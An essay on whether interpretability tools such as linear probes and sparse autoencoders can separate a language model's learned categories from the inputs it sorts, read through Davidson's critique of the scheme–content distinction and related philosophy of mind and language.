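# Whether interpretability methods can separate a model's conceptual scheme from the content it organises

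## Scheme, content and the parts of a neural network

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that a thinker, a language or a theory uses to sort content. The content is said to be sensations, experience or the world itself, depending on the philosopher. For example, one zoologist groups whales with fish because they swim, and another groups them with cows because of their ancestry. On the usual picture, both are sorting the same animals under different schemes. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, began with stock descriptions of schemes, such as "systems of categories that give form to the data of sensation", and argued that nobody can make the distinction between scheme and content intelligible.

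Interpretability researchers, who look inside neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs, make a similar distinction between the categories a network has learned and the inputs it sorts with them. Whether their methods can separate the two depends on what in a network would count as scheme and what as content.

### From Kant to Quine

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant traced knowledge to two capacities of the mind. The first receives impressions, and through it we are given objects. Kant called what it supplies "intuitions". The second thinks about those objects by means of concepts. Kant held that knowledge requires both intuitions and concepts: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." He took this as a strong reason for carefully distinguishing what each capacity contributes in philosophical analysis.

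For Kant there was a single, unchanging scheme. Oprea stresses in *On the Origins of the Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that Kant's forms of knowledge hold for every field and every period. Makeeva and Smirnov (2020) add in *Conceptual Schemes and Relativism* that Kant never used the phrase "conceptual scheme" and gave language no important role in forming one. German writers of the next generations, including Herder and Humboldt, tied ways of ordering experience to particular peoples and their languages, so there could be many schemes.

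C. I. Lewis, who taught Quine at Harvard, gave the distinction its standard twentieth-century form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains that he found three elements in any perception: the given (the immediate data of sense), the act of interpreting it, and the concept that guides the interpretation. Someone looking at a table is aware of certain colours and shapes. Applying the concept of a table adds expectations, such as that an outstretched hand will meet something hard. Applying the concept of a hallucinated table to the same colours and shapes would add different expectations. An adult and a child may share the given but conceptualise it differently. But Lewis also held in 1929 that the given never occurs in cognition without interpretation, so it is an abstraction we reach by reflecting on ordinary experience. He also called the given ineffable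 but wanted it to serve as the ground for beliefs, and it is hard to see how something ineffable could do that.

W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, rejected the idea that experience bears on beliefs one at a time. He compared all knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, people must revise something, but they have a good deal of choice about what. A statement such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street" lies near the edge, meaning that people would readily revise it after walking down the street. The laws of logic lie deep in the interior, but even they are open to revision. Quine still called the conceptual scheme of science a tool for predicting future experience from past experience. He thought that science as a whole depends on both language and experience, but that it makes no sense to divide a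 single statement into a linguistic part and a factual part.

Historians and philosophers of science then pushed the idea towards relativism. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both argued that rival scientific traditions can have schemes with no common measure. Oprea recounts one of Feyerabend's examples, in which force is the cause of motion for Aristotle and of acceleration for Newton, so the same word belongs to two different systems of concepts.

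These writers differ over how separable scheme and content are. Kant and Lewis claimed only that analysis can tell the two apart, and both denied that either yields knowledge without the other. Quine accepted the division for science as a whole but not for single sentences. Davidson called the dualism of scheme and content a third dogma of empiricism and rejected all of these versions, because he thought the idea of an uninterpreted content makes no sense.

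### One sentence inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" to illustrate how researchers test such models for grammar. An English speaker would continue with "are", because the subject is "keys", while a system that relied on the nearest noun would continue with "is".

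A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer would cut this fragment into five tokens, one for each word. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "cabinet" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to the results and passes them on. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, the layers also mix information between tokens, so the vector at "cabinet" can reflect the plural noun three words earlier. The network uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. If the model has learned agreement, "are" gets a higher probability than "is".

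The multipliers in those weighted sums are the weights. During training, the network predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network uses the same ones for every sentence. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input, so activations change with the sentence. A language model computes one such vector for each token, and for the fragment about the keys the interesting one is usually at the last word.

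A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its entries, and we can measure how far the point lies along any direction. If an activation is (3, 1, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), we multiply entry by entry and add, which gives a distance of 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4 along that direction. Many interpretability researchers think that networks encode properties of their inputs as directions like this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, which corresponds to a single entry in the vector, would stand for one property, but they found neurons that respond to several unrelated properties. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons in a layer by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

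A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. To study grammatical number, she collects sentences, marks each subject as singular or plural, records the activations at one layer, and fits a direction and a threshold to separate plural from singular. She then tests the probe on new sentences. High accuracy means that number can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, she has to change the activations and observe the output. Millière and Buckner cite such an experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased the information about number from a model's activations and found that the model got worse at verb agreement.

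A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds an activation from a few directions in a dictionary, which often holds many more directions than the activation has entries. For each activation, the SAE computes a code, a list of numbers giving the strength of each direction, nearly all of them zero. It multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. Training rewards a close match with the original activation and penalises a code with too many active entries. The activation at "cabinet" might be rebuilt as 2.1 times one direction plus 0.7 times another plus a handful more. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a direction is active and proposes a name for it, such as "plural subject". An SAE therefore needs human categories only at this last step, whereas a probe needs them from the start.

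### Four places to draw the line

None of the philosophers above was writing about neural networks, and their texts do not determine which parts of a network would be the scheme. There are at least four reasonable ways to assign scheme and content to the parts. These are analytical proposals, not positions that interpretability researchers have taken. A method that separates scheme from content under one assignment may fail to do so under another.

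Reading (a) takes the weights as the scheme and the inputs as the content. This is attractive because the weights stay the same while the sentences change, and because they serve to predict later text from earlier text, which is close to the job Quine gave the conceptual scheme of science. In one sense the separation is trivial, since the weights are in one file and the sentence is in another. It would be more informative to separate what each contributes to the result. An experimenter can run one sentence through two networks and attribute the difference in activations to the weights, or run two sentences through one network and attribute the difference to the sentences. But she cannot divide a single activation into a part due to the weights and a part due to the sentence, just as she cannot say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

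Besides categories, the weights also hold whatever information the model has learned about particular things, such as Paris or penicillin. Isolating a system of categories in a narrower sense would require finding a line within the weights between the means of sorting and the information sorted, and Quine's argument gives some reason to expect that no sharp line exists.

On reading (b), the scheme is a feature dictionary and the content is the code. An SAE produces these as two separate objects, but the split may belong to the SAE rather than the network. For the dictionary to count as the network's own scheme, it should be identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, up to harmless relabelling. Retraining the SAE from a different random start should give the same categories. Changing the strength of a dictionary direction should also change the network's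 output in a way that fits the direction's name. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single correct decomposition. They trace the hope for one to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", and reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and treat no level as privileged. If they are right, a dictionary can be useful for a purpose without being the network's scheme.

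Reading (b) has another oddity that would remain even if every SAE returned the same dictionary. The number 2.1 means something only because it is attached to a particular direction in the dictionary, so the code is the activation already sorted. If anything here resembles unsorted content, it is the activation before the SAE processes it, along with any part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

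On reading (c), the scheme is the researcher's set of labels, which lies outside the network, and the content is the activations that the labels sort. The two are independent in one respect, since deleting the labels "singular" and "plural" from the dataset would leave every activation unchanged. But a probe that sorts the sentences correctly may reflect a division that the network makes, or it may succeed only because a classifier can easily find some boundary in a space of thousands of dimensions. To separate scheme from content, the researcher would have to show how much of the probe's success comes from what the network learned and how much from the labels and the fitting. Comparisons with scrambled labels, a rival set of labels, or a random baseline such as an untrained network can help. Good results on all of them would still leave open whether the network has further categories that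 nobody thought to label.

Reading (d) is the most ambitious and the closest to what the philosophers were discussing. The scheme is the model's whole system of representation, and the content is the world. To separate them, someone would have to describe the world without relying on the model's categories, then show how those categories divide it up. People can describe the world in human terms, for example by listing the actual keys and cabinets, but that compares the model's scheme with a human one. A stricter test would require a description in nobody's categories, which Davidson thought unintelligible.

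Reading (d) is harder still for language models, because most of what they learn about the world comes through text. Millière and Buckner point out that tracking the subject of a sentence is a purely linguistic function. Representing keys, the metal objects, would require internal states whose function is to carry information about those objects. The training text provides an indirect causal link to them, but next-token prediction does not seem like an objective that would create that function. Mollo and Millière, whose work they cite, argue that later stages of training can create it. A successful probe for grammatical number is not evidence for either side.

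### Three neighbouring distinctions

An analytic truth is true by virtue of meaning alone, as "a unicorn has a horn" is supposed to be. A synthetic truth, such as "there are no unicorns", also depends on how the world is. The logical positivists, the empiricists around Rudolf Carnap, came close to treating the analytic truths as the conceptual scheme written out in sentences. According to Makeeva and Smirnov, they took the analytic sentences of logic and mathematics to hold the conceptual framework together. But one can drop the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths and keep the one between scheme and content, as Quine did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists them as separate theses in Lewis's system. So even if nobody can divide what a model has stored into truths about the word "key" and facts about keys, the model might still have a conceptual scheme, though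 one without a list of sentences that are true by definition.

The word "content" causes more confusion, because philosophers of mind use it in another sense. They distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state that does the representing, from its representational content, which is what the state represents. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coastline is what they represent. In the sentence about the keys, the vehicle might be the activation's position along some direction in a middle layer, and the representational content would be that the subject is plural. This content is already interpreted, because "plural" is a category, and an inventory of everything a model can represent would come close to a description of its scheme. So representational content belongs mostly on the side of the scheme, if it has a place in the older distinction at all.

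Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of representation have converged. The vehicle must reliably carry information about the thing represented, and the system must use that information in its further processing. Probes can test whether the information is present, and interventions can test whether the system uses it. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires some account of what the state is supposed to track. They suggest how an experimenter with such an account could look for error. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. The experimenter checks whether the probe classifies the activation as "plural", then shifts the activation to the "singular" side and checks whether the model now produces a singular verb. If both checks succeed, she has some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. This procedure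 can tie a vehicle fairly closely to its representational content, but it takes the category of grammatical number as given.

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle and what it represents, sometimes within one article. A philosopher's essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which puts features in the input image. Elhage and colleagues (2022) use "feature" mostly for properties such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but at times for directions in activation space.

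The slip matters for the question about schemes because the two kinds of feature need not match one to one. Two directions might both respond to plural subjects, or a single direction might respond to both plural subjects and something unrelated. An SAE's dictionary is a list of features in the internal sense. It becomes a list of categories only when someone has established which property of the inputs each direction responds to. A reader commenting on the essay adds that some researchers pick out features by local statistical patterns and others by their effect on the whole computation. A basic SAE relies on local statistical patterns, so the directions it finds may not be the ones the network's output depends on.

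### Inputs that people have already sorted

Lewis's given was supposed to be what remains of a perception after one subtracts everything that could be mistaken. The phrase "the keys to the cabinet" contains no such remainder, because its writer had already identified certain objects as keys, treated them as more than one, and related them to a cabinet. English grammar then required a plural ending.

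The tokenizer also divides the text. If its vocabulary contains "keys" as one item, the network receives a token with no visible relation to "key" and has to learn the connection from how the two occur in text. If the tokenizer splits the word into "key" and "s", the plural ending gets its own token. In both cases the network starts from units that an earlier program derived from human-written text, not from an undivided stream.

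Training repeats this on an enormous scale. Millière and Buckner discuss a theory that locates meaning in the relations between concepts. Its defenders regard text as rich evidence of those relations because people use the concepts to produce it. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, then adds example answers that people have selected and people's rankings of the model's replies. Image models may be a little closer to the philosophers' picture, since pixels come from a camera rather than a vocabulary, but people chose what to photograph and, for many classifiers, supplied the labels.

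When a probe finds a human category in a language model, therefore, the category may have come from the text. This is not a problem for grammatical number, which is a property of text, but it matters for a category such as "tree", because a model could follow the way people write about trees without dividing up the world as they do. It also limits what reading (a) can show. An experimenter can learn something about how two sets of weights differ by comparing them on the same sentence, but that sentence already reflects somebody's conceptual scheme.

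## Davidson's argument that scheme and content cannot be separated

Davidson's 1974 paper argues against conceptual relativism, the doctrine that what is real or true depends on one's conceptual scheme. Relativists often describe schemes as different points of view on the same scene. Davidson replied that two points of view make sense only if we can place both on one map, and that having such a map contradicts the claim that they cannot be compared. He thought relativists themselves compared schemes in practice. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that Hopi could not be calibrated against English, yet he used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences mean.

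The phrase "third dogma" alludes to Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Quine's two were the split between analytic and synthetic truths and reductionism, the belief that every meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience. Davidson thought Quine had kept a third, the division between scheme and content. He attacked it by asking how we could ever tell that somebody had a scheme different from ours, considering complete difference first and then partial difference.

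### Schemes as languages

Davidson began by tying schemes to languages. People with different schemes have different languages, but speakers of different languages, such as German and English, can share a scheme as long as we can translate between them. A scheme therefore corresponds to a set of languages that translate into one another, and people have a different scheme from ours if we cannot translate their language into ours. He gave two reasons for not looking for schemes behind language. First, if the mind had categories different from those of its language, there would be two organisers and we would have to ask which took priority. Second, if the mind could meet reality without any categories, it would lack the traits that make it a mind.

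Davidson believed that nothing untranslatable is a language, but he admitted that merely decreeing this would be unsatisfactory. He pointed out that speaking takes many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that it is hard to see how we could attribute these to a speaker without understanding the words. He also answered the objection that a language might be translatable only through a chain. Saturnian might translate into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian, while Plutonian was too remote from English to translate directly. Davidson replied that we would have to know that the Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian and not doing something else, and we could know that only by trusting our own translation of Saturnian.

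A new vocabulary does not by itself show a new conceptual scheme. Davidson imagined himself as Minister of Scientific Language, ordering people to talk about physiological states instead of emotions and thoughts. They might adopt the new words but use them exactly as they had used the old ones.

Quine accepted the link between schemes and languages. He replied that he would have been content to write of a language "awkward or baffling to translate" where he had written of a very alien scheme. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, quotes this reply but rejects the link. He points out that nobody seriously thinks all speakers of Chinese share a scheme foreign to all speakers of English. For Wang, a scheme is what shapes beliefs, such as the taxonomy behind a scientific theory, and a taxonomy is not a set of sentences and is neither true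 nor false.

This seems right about the two zoologists who group whales differently, since both may speak English. Davidson could answer that each can explain the other's grouping in a sentence or two, so they differ only over what to call a fish. Wang needs a difference in taxonomy that is hard to explain this way.

### A content common to all schemes

Relativists say that two languages that cannot be translated into each other can still be schemes for the same thing, and not unrelated activities, because both deal with the same content. Davidson argued that this content would have to be common to the schemes, neutral between them and outside them all. It would also have to be uninterpreted, because if it were the things both languages describe, such as trees and rabbits, we could use those things to translate one language into the other.

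Wang thinks relativists should refuse this demand. He grants that raw, unconceptualised input is a myth, but he sees no reason why common content must also be neutral, and he calls his alternative "commonality without neutrality". He suggests that people everywhere share some basic concepts that human evolution produced, including those of a lasting object, space and time, and oneself. These concepts already shape ordinary experience, in which people see a flower on a table rather than a patch of colour. Cultures and sciences then sort that shared experience further, in different ways. For example, two groups with normal vision may see colour samples alike but sort them under quite different systems of colour concepts.

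Wang holds that the line between scheme and content is relative and can move. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of a river, whose bed guides the water while the water slowly reshapes the bed. He also holds that we need some such line, because if nothing separated a framework from the beliefs people state in it, nobody could tell a difference in concepts from a difference in belief.

Davidson could accept much of this. He allowed that one language may have predicates that another lacks, provided both pick out the same objects, and colour vocabularies are a mild case. Wang hopes to recover more, including a way to make sense of Kuhn's remark that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. He makes plausible a distinction between earlier and later rounds of sorting. The distinction is usable, but it does not support the idea of schemes so different that their users could not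 understand each other.

### Organising a closet and an ocean

Davidson sorted the verbs that believers in conceptual schemes use to describe them into two groups. The first includes "organise", "systematise" and "divide up", and the second includes "fit", "predict", "account for" and "face". In both groups, the thing organised or fitted is either the world or experience.

Something can be organised only if it contains several things to arrange. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. If a friend asked you to leave those alone and organise the closet itself, you would not know where to start. You would have the same trouble organising the Pacific Ocean, unless that meant straightening its shores or moving its islands. Experience raises the same problem. We can divide it into items such as a stubbed toe, a lost button and the sound of an oboe, but we do so by familiar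 principles, and a language that organised those items would be very like our own. A language also has to deal with knives, railroads and mountains, so one that organised only sensations would hardly be a language.

Hilary Putnam denied that the world is divided into objects before we describe it. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?* (Thompson, 1991) explains his view that it makes sense to ask what objects the world consists of only within some theory or description. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Putnam gives the example of a world with three individuals. A logician like Carnap counts three objects. A Polish logician, who holds that any objects taken together make up a further object, counts seven: the three individuals, the three pairs and the trio. Putnam thought that both were right and that nothing in the world favours one way of counting.

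The example casts doubt on two premises. The logicians disagree about which objects there are, so they seem to lack the common stock of objects that Davidson required for any comparison. Yet they can translate each other easily. The first logician can read "There are seven objects" as "there are seven ways to pick one or more of the three individuals". By the translation test they share a scheme, although it is natural to say that they divide the same small world into objects in two different ways.

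Putnam had to describe his world to pose the puzzle, and he described it as containing three individuals. The second logician could object that this is the first logician's way of counting, and start instead from seven objects, three of which have no smaller parts. Both starting points work, which supports Putnam's view that counting is relative. But it doesn't support the idea of undivided content, since both logicians begin with objects of some sort.

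Thompson raises a further difficulty for Putnam, who agreed with Davidson that we can interpret other people only by crediting them with concepts we share. This seems to commit Putnam to a single scheme for everyone we regard as a person. Thompson cannot see what such a scheme would explain, and sides with Davidson.

### Fitting the evidence

The verbs of fitting apply to whole sentences and theories, not to single words. A theory fits experience if the evidence supports it. A false theory can fit the evidence that people happen to have, so Davidson considered all possible evidence. He argued that a theory that fits all of it is simply true, and that talk of fitting adds nothing. For example, "My skin is warm" is true exactly when the speaker's skin is warm. To state that condition, we mention skin and warmth but nothing further, such as a fact or an experience, for the sentence to match.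 Saying that an acceptable scheme fits experience therefore only means that it is true, or largely true, since people who share a scheme may disagree over details.

Quine's reply, *On the Very Idea of a Third Dogma*, depends on a distinction that Bergström quotes in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*. Quine agreed that empiricism fails as a theory of truth but kept it as a theory of evidence, because without a contribution from experience science would be "solely a quest for internal coherence". By experience he meant the triggering of nerve endings, which he took to be all the evidence anybody ultimately has for a picture of the world.

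Davidson did not accept the compromise. In other papers, he held that a nerve firing can cause a belief but only another belief can justify one. He also feared that a layer of evidence between us and the world would invite scepticism, since we might get the same impressions in a very different world.

Bergström defends Quine with a thought experiment. Somebody secretly stimulates a man's nerve endings as rain outside the window would, and the man concludes that it is raining. He is wrong, but he has used the sentence "It is raining" as he learned to, and Bergström counts his belief as justified. If somebody had instead altered the inside of the man's nervous system, with the same result, the belief would not be justified, because the man would have lost his competence with the sentence. The thought experiment makes it plausible that an input can support a belief without being a belief itself,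 but it does not show that two people's schemes could fit the same inputs and be untranslatable into each other.

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell agreed with Davidson that the dualism of scheme and content is incoherent, but thought he was wrong about experience. Empiricists had wanted experience to act as a tribunal that restricts what we may believe. As *Conceptual schemes and empiricism*, a defence of Davidson, reports the criticism, unconceptualised experience lies outside what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where one thing can justify another, so it cannot justify or count against a belief. McDowell still wanted to keep the tribunal because, if experience only causes beliefs, it is hard to see how thought is answerable to the world at all. Dingli describes his charge that Davidson had rejected a condition for beliefs to have empirical content.

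McDowell's remedy was to treat experience as conceptual from the start. A woman who looks at a table sees that there are keys on it, and what she sees can already be a reason for a belief. *McDowell's Dogmatic Empiricism* (2007) describes the proposal as a minimal empiricism that avoids all three dogmas. If the proposal works, Davidson was too quick to suppose that nothing distinctive would be left of empiricism. But it does not help to separate scheme from content, because an experience that is already conceptual has no content separate from its concepts.

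### Truth and translation

A scheme different from ours would now have to be, in Davidson's words, "largely true but not translatable". To use this as a test, we would have to understand truth independently of translation. Davidson turned to the logician Alfred Tarski's Convention T, which requires an adequate theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence of that language, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p". Here s describes the sentence, and p is the sentence itself or its translation into the language of the theory. For example, a theory of truth for German, written in English, must yield "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", and supplying the right-hand side requires translating the German. Davidson thought that Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. Since it relies on translation, he saw little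 hope for a test that separates truth from translation.

This step is more open to doubt than the earlier ones. Davidson himself said that Convention T is not a definition of truth. A traveller who receives a letter in an unknown script may have good reason to think it contains only truths, because an honest friend wrote it, and she seems to understand that thought. But she cannot find out that the letter is true by examining it, and she assumes that somebody can read it. A test for alien schemes could not make that assumption, because it would have to work on a language that nobody could read.

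Wang attacks the premise for a different reason. He says that on Davidson's account, a change of scheme means that people accept many sentences they used to reject and reject many they used to accept. This presupposes that speakers of each language can judge the other's sentences true or false. As a counterexample, Wang gives a claim that a physician in traditional Chinese medicine might make, that an excess of yin in the spleen makes it painful. He thinks a Western doctor would not understand what this asserts, and for her it would be neither true nor false. The two medical languages would then lack the shared truths that Davidson's interpreter has to start from.

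Wang, however, explains in English both the physician's claim and the principle behind it, that illness comes from an imbalance between yin and yang. A doctor who reads the explanation may well decide that the theory is false, or that "yin" refers to nothing in the body. Her initial confusion shows that the theory is unfamiliar, and Davidson never denied that translation can be difficult.

### The ketch, the yawl and partial failure

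Hough (2001), in *Davidson's Third Dogma*, argues that Davidson's attack on the dualism of scheme and content does not depend on his theory of how to interpret a stranger's speech from scratch. This is a fair reading of Davidson's case against complete failure of translation, but the second half of his paper, on partial failure, openly relies on the theory.

A relativist might make the weaker claim that most of one language can be translated into another, and that the part that can't be shows a difference in concepts. Davidson replied that an interpreter can at best observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true. That depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, so she has to work out the two together.

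Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". Both kinds of boat have a main mast and a smaller one behind it, and they differ in where the smaller mast stands. You can take him to mean what you mean by "yawl" and to have a false belief about the boat, or you can take him to use the word differently and to have a true one. The second reading is more plausible if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, since he probably saw where the smaller mast was.

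Friends share enough language to settle most questions about whether they differ in concepts or in beliefs. An interpreter who meets a complete stranger has to begin by assuming that most of what he accepts is true by her own lights, because she cannot identify his mistakes until she has matched his sentences with hers. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought we have no choice about it. She can then make sense of disagreement only against a background of agreement. If the stranger rejects a sentence that her whole community firmly accepts, she may be inclined to say that he has a different conceptual scheme, but she may instead adjust her translation elsewhere and say that he has a different opinion. Davidson concluded that no principle or evidence can force her to attribute the difference to concepts rather than beliefs.

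Davidson thought some interpretations were better than others, since he called one account of the yawl remark more plausible. But he held that only the interpretation that works best overall fixes the boundary between concept and belief. Critics have concentrated on his principle of charity. Wang calls it untenable, and Hough argues that Davidson, in a later paper, is not justified in ruling out the possibility that most of a person's beliefs are false.

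Bergström describes a case in which even full knowledge of a man's nerves would not settle what he means by a word. The man learns the word "red" in the usual way. Later something, perhaps a strange pair of spectacles, makes green things cause the nerve firings that red things used to cause, and he starts to call green things "red". Davidson tied the meaning of such words to the objects and events that people talk about, so on his theory the man's "red" now means green. Quine tied it to the nerve firings, so on his theory the word has kept its meaning and the man is wrong about the colour of the things he sees. Bergström finds Quine's verdict more natural but doubts that the two theories disagree about any real fact.

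Davidson also rejected the conclusion that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one". He kept the ordinary notion of truth, on which familiar objects make our sentences true or false without any scheme in between.

### Which premises reach a neural network

Davidson and these critics were arguing about speakers, so applying their arguments to networks requires further analysis. An interpreter has only a speaker's words and behaviour to go on, whereas researchers with access to a network can also read its weights and activations, even if they don't know what any of them represents.

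The premise that ties schemes to languages is weaker on readings (a) and (b), where the scheme is the weights or a feature dictionary, because nobody has to translate anything to find that two schemes differ. Two dictionaries for the same layer are lists of vectors, and a program can compute the angle between each direction in one and the closest direction in the other. Thompson's objection to Putnam, which is about people, supports the same conclusion. Putnam kept the idea of schemes because he thought that representations of the world help to explain successful behaviour. Thompson objects that such representations belong to the causal workings of an organism and probably will not match anyone's conceptual scheme. Interpretability researchers study causal workings, and nothing in Davidson's argument counts against comparing those.

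Two different lists of vectors may still express the same system of categories, however, because differently placed directions may play the same role, just as the people under Davidson's Minister of Scientific Language may use new words for old thoughts. To claim that one dictionary has a category the other lacks, a researcher has to say in her own language what each direction responds to. "This direction is active if and only if the subject is plural" has the form of Tarski's formula, with a state of the network on the left and her own words on the right.

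Suppose an interpretability researcher finds a direction that reliably changes a model's output, but nobody can say what it represents. Davidson could ask why we should count untranslatable noise as language. There is no similar reason to doubt that the direction exists, because the researcher can measure it and its effects. But his argument does count against calling the direction a concept until someone finds a description that fits it, even a very long one.

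Davidson's closet argument also applies less well to networks. The tokens that a network receives are separate items, like shoes and shirts, and so are its activations, which researchers can record before they train any SAE. A single activation, though, raises the same problem as Davidson's ocean, because it can be divided into parts in more than one way. The vector (3, 1) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1), but it is also 2 times (1, 1) plus 1 times (1, −1). Nothing in the vector makes one division better than the other. An SAE selects one by a rule that its designers supplied, the preference for few active entries.

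Tokens are not the uninterpreted content that Davidson attacked, because people and a tokenizer have already organised them. They fit Wang's version of the scheme-content distinction better. An experimenter can compare how two networks process the same sentence without assuming that the sentence, or any other part of the comparison, is free of human concepts.

Fitting also has a clearer meaning for networks than Davidson allowed it for theories. In training, the usual penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The average penalty measures how well the network fits a body of text. It is defined without reference to truth, so a network could closely fit false text, such as the writings of astrologers. On reading (a), fitting is therefore a real relation distinct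 from truth, much as Quine wanted the relation of evidence to be. But it does not identify a scheme, since two networks with the same average penalty may sort their inputs differently inside.

On reading (c), the scheme is a researcher's list of labels. The list is already part of a language we speak, so Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes does not apply to it. His warning against concluding that everyone shares a single scheme still does. If a probe recovers "singular" and "plural", the activations contain a division that matches ours on the sentences tested, but it would be rash to infer that the network and its researchers share a scheme.

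Davidson's argument applies fully to reading (d), because its content is the world. Anyone who looks for a neutral description of that world faces the same problem as in Davidson's examples of the closet and the ocean.

The argument about partial failure applies wherever someone tries to separate a model's categories from its information, including within the weights. Suppose a captioning model labels photographs of ketches "yawl". A researcher trains a probe on the position of the smaller mast and finds that the activations register it correctly. This is like checking your companion's eyesight, and it favours the view that the model uses the word differently. But this reading of the probe already credits the model with a category, the position of a mast, so her evidence depends on interpretation. A complete record of the activations would not settle Bergström's spectacles case either. If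 a filter over the camera made green things produce the activations that red things used to produce, she would still have to decide whether the model's category follows the activations or the things in front of the lens.

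## Probing and the categories chosen in advance

Probing fits reading (c), which treats a researcher's labels as the scheme and the activations as the content, because researchers have to list the labels before they can train a probe.

### Building a linear probe

A researcher who probes for grammatical number starts with sentences she has labelled "singular" or "plural". For each sentence, she saves the activation h at one layer, for example at the last word before the verb. A linear probe has a list of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a single number b, called the bias. It multiplies w and h entry by entry, adds up the results and then adds b to get the score w·h + b. A positive score means "plural" and a negative one means "singular".

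With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −2, the activation (3, 1, 2) scores 3.4 − 2 = 1.4, so the probe classifies it as plural. The activation (1, 4, 0.5) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies it as singular. The second entry has no effect because its weight is zero.

A common way to find w and b is logistic regression. It turns each score s into a probability of "plural", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 1.4 becomes about 0.80. An optimisation procedure then adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the plural sentences minus the average activation of the singular ones. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences she held back. These usually resemble the ones she used for fitting, so a probe that passes may still fail when the surrounding conversation changes.

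She chose the labels before she recorded any activations. The probe will put any vector into one of her two classes, including the activation for "Ouch!", which has no subject, and it can't show that the model sorts sentences differently. Much of the work in probing therefore goes into the labels. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probes for four concepts. To validate the classifiers, students labelled 360 to 600 examples per concept, some of which were quite subjective.

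High accuracy on the held-back sentences shows that the probe can recover the researcher's distinction from the activations. People often take this accuracy as support for one of three claims, each of which needs its own test: that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, or that the network uses it.

### Present or easy to extract

Any classifier that beats chance on new inputs, however complicated, is enough to show that the information is present in a model's activations. This is a low bar. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input determines a deterministic model's activations, so they contain only information that was already in the input. A probe can show at most that the network has kept the information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough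 probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

ELMo, an early network whose word vectors depend on the sentence, illustrates the problem. A linear probe for parts of speech, such as noun or adverb, reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer. It reached 96.3% on a version that kept ELMo's basic word vectors but replaced the layers that process context with untrained ones. Judging by accuracy alone, learning from context seems to have contributed almost nothing.

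Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "key" might always be an adverb and "cabinet" a verb. No network could have learned these labels from English, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

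On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one could learn almost any labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by 0.1 points. In a second task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with a hidden layer scored 93.0% on random attachments and 92.3% on real ones.

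Selectivity also changes the conclusion about the untrained layers. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on those layers and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. This suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words and more on something the network had learned.

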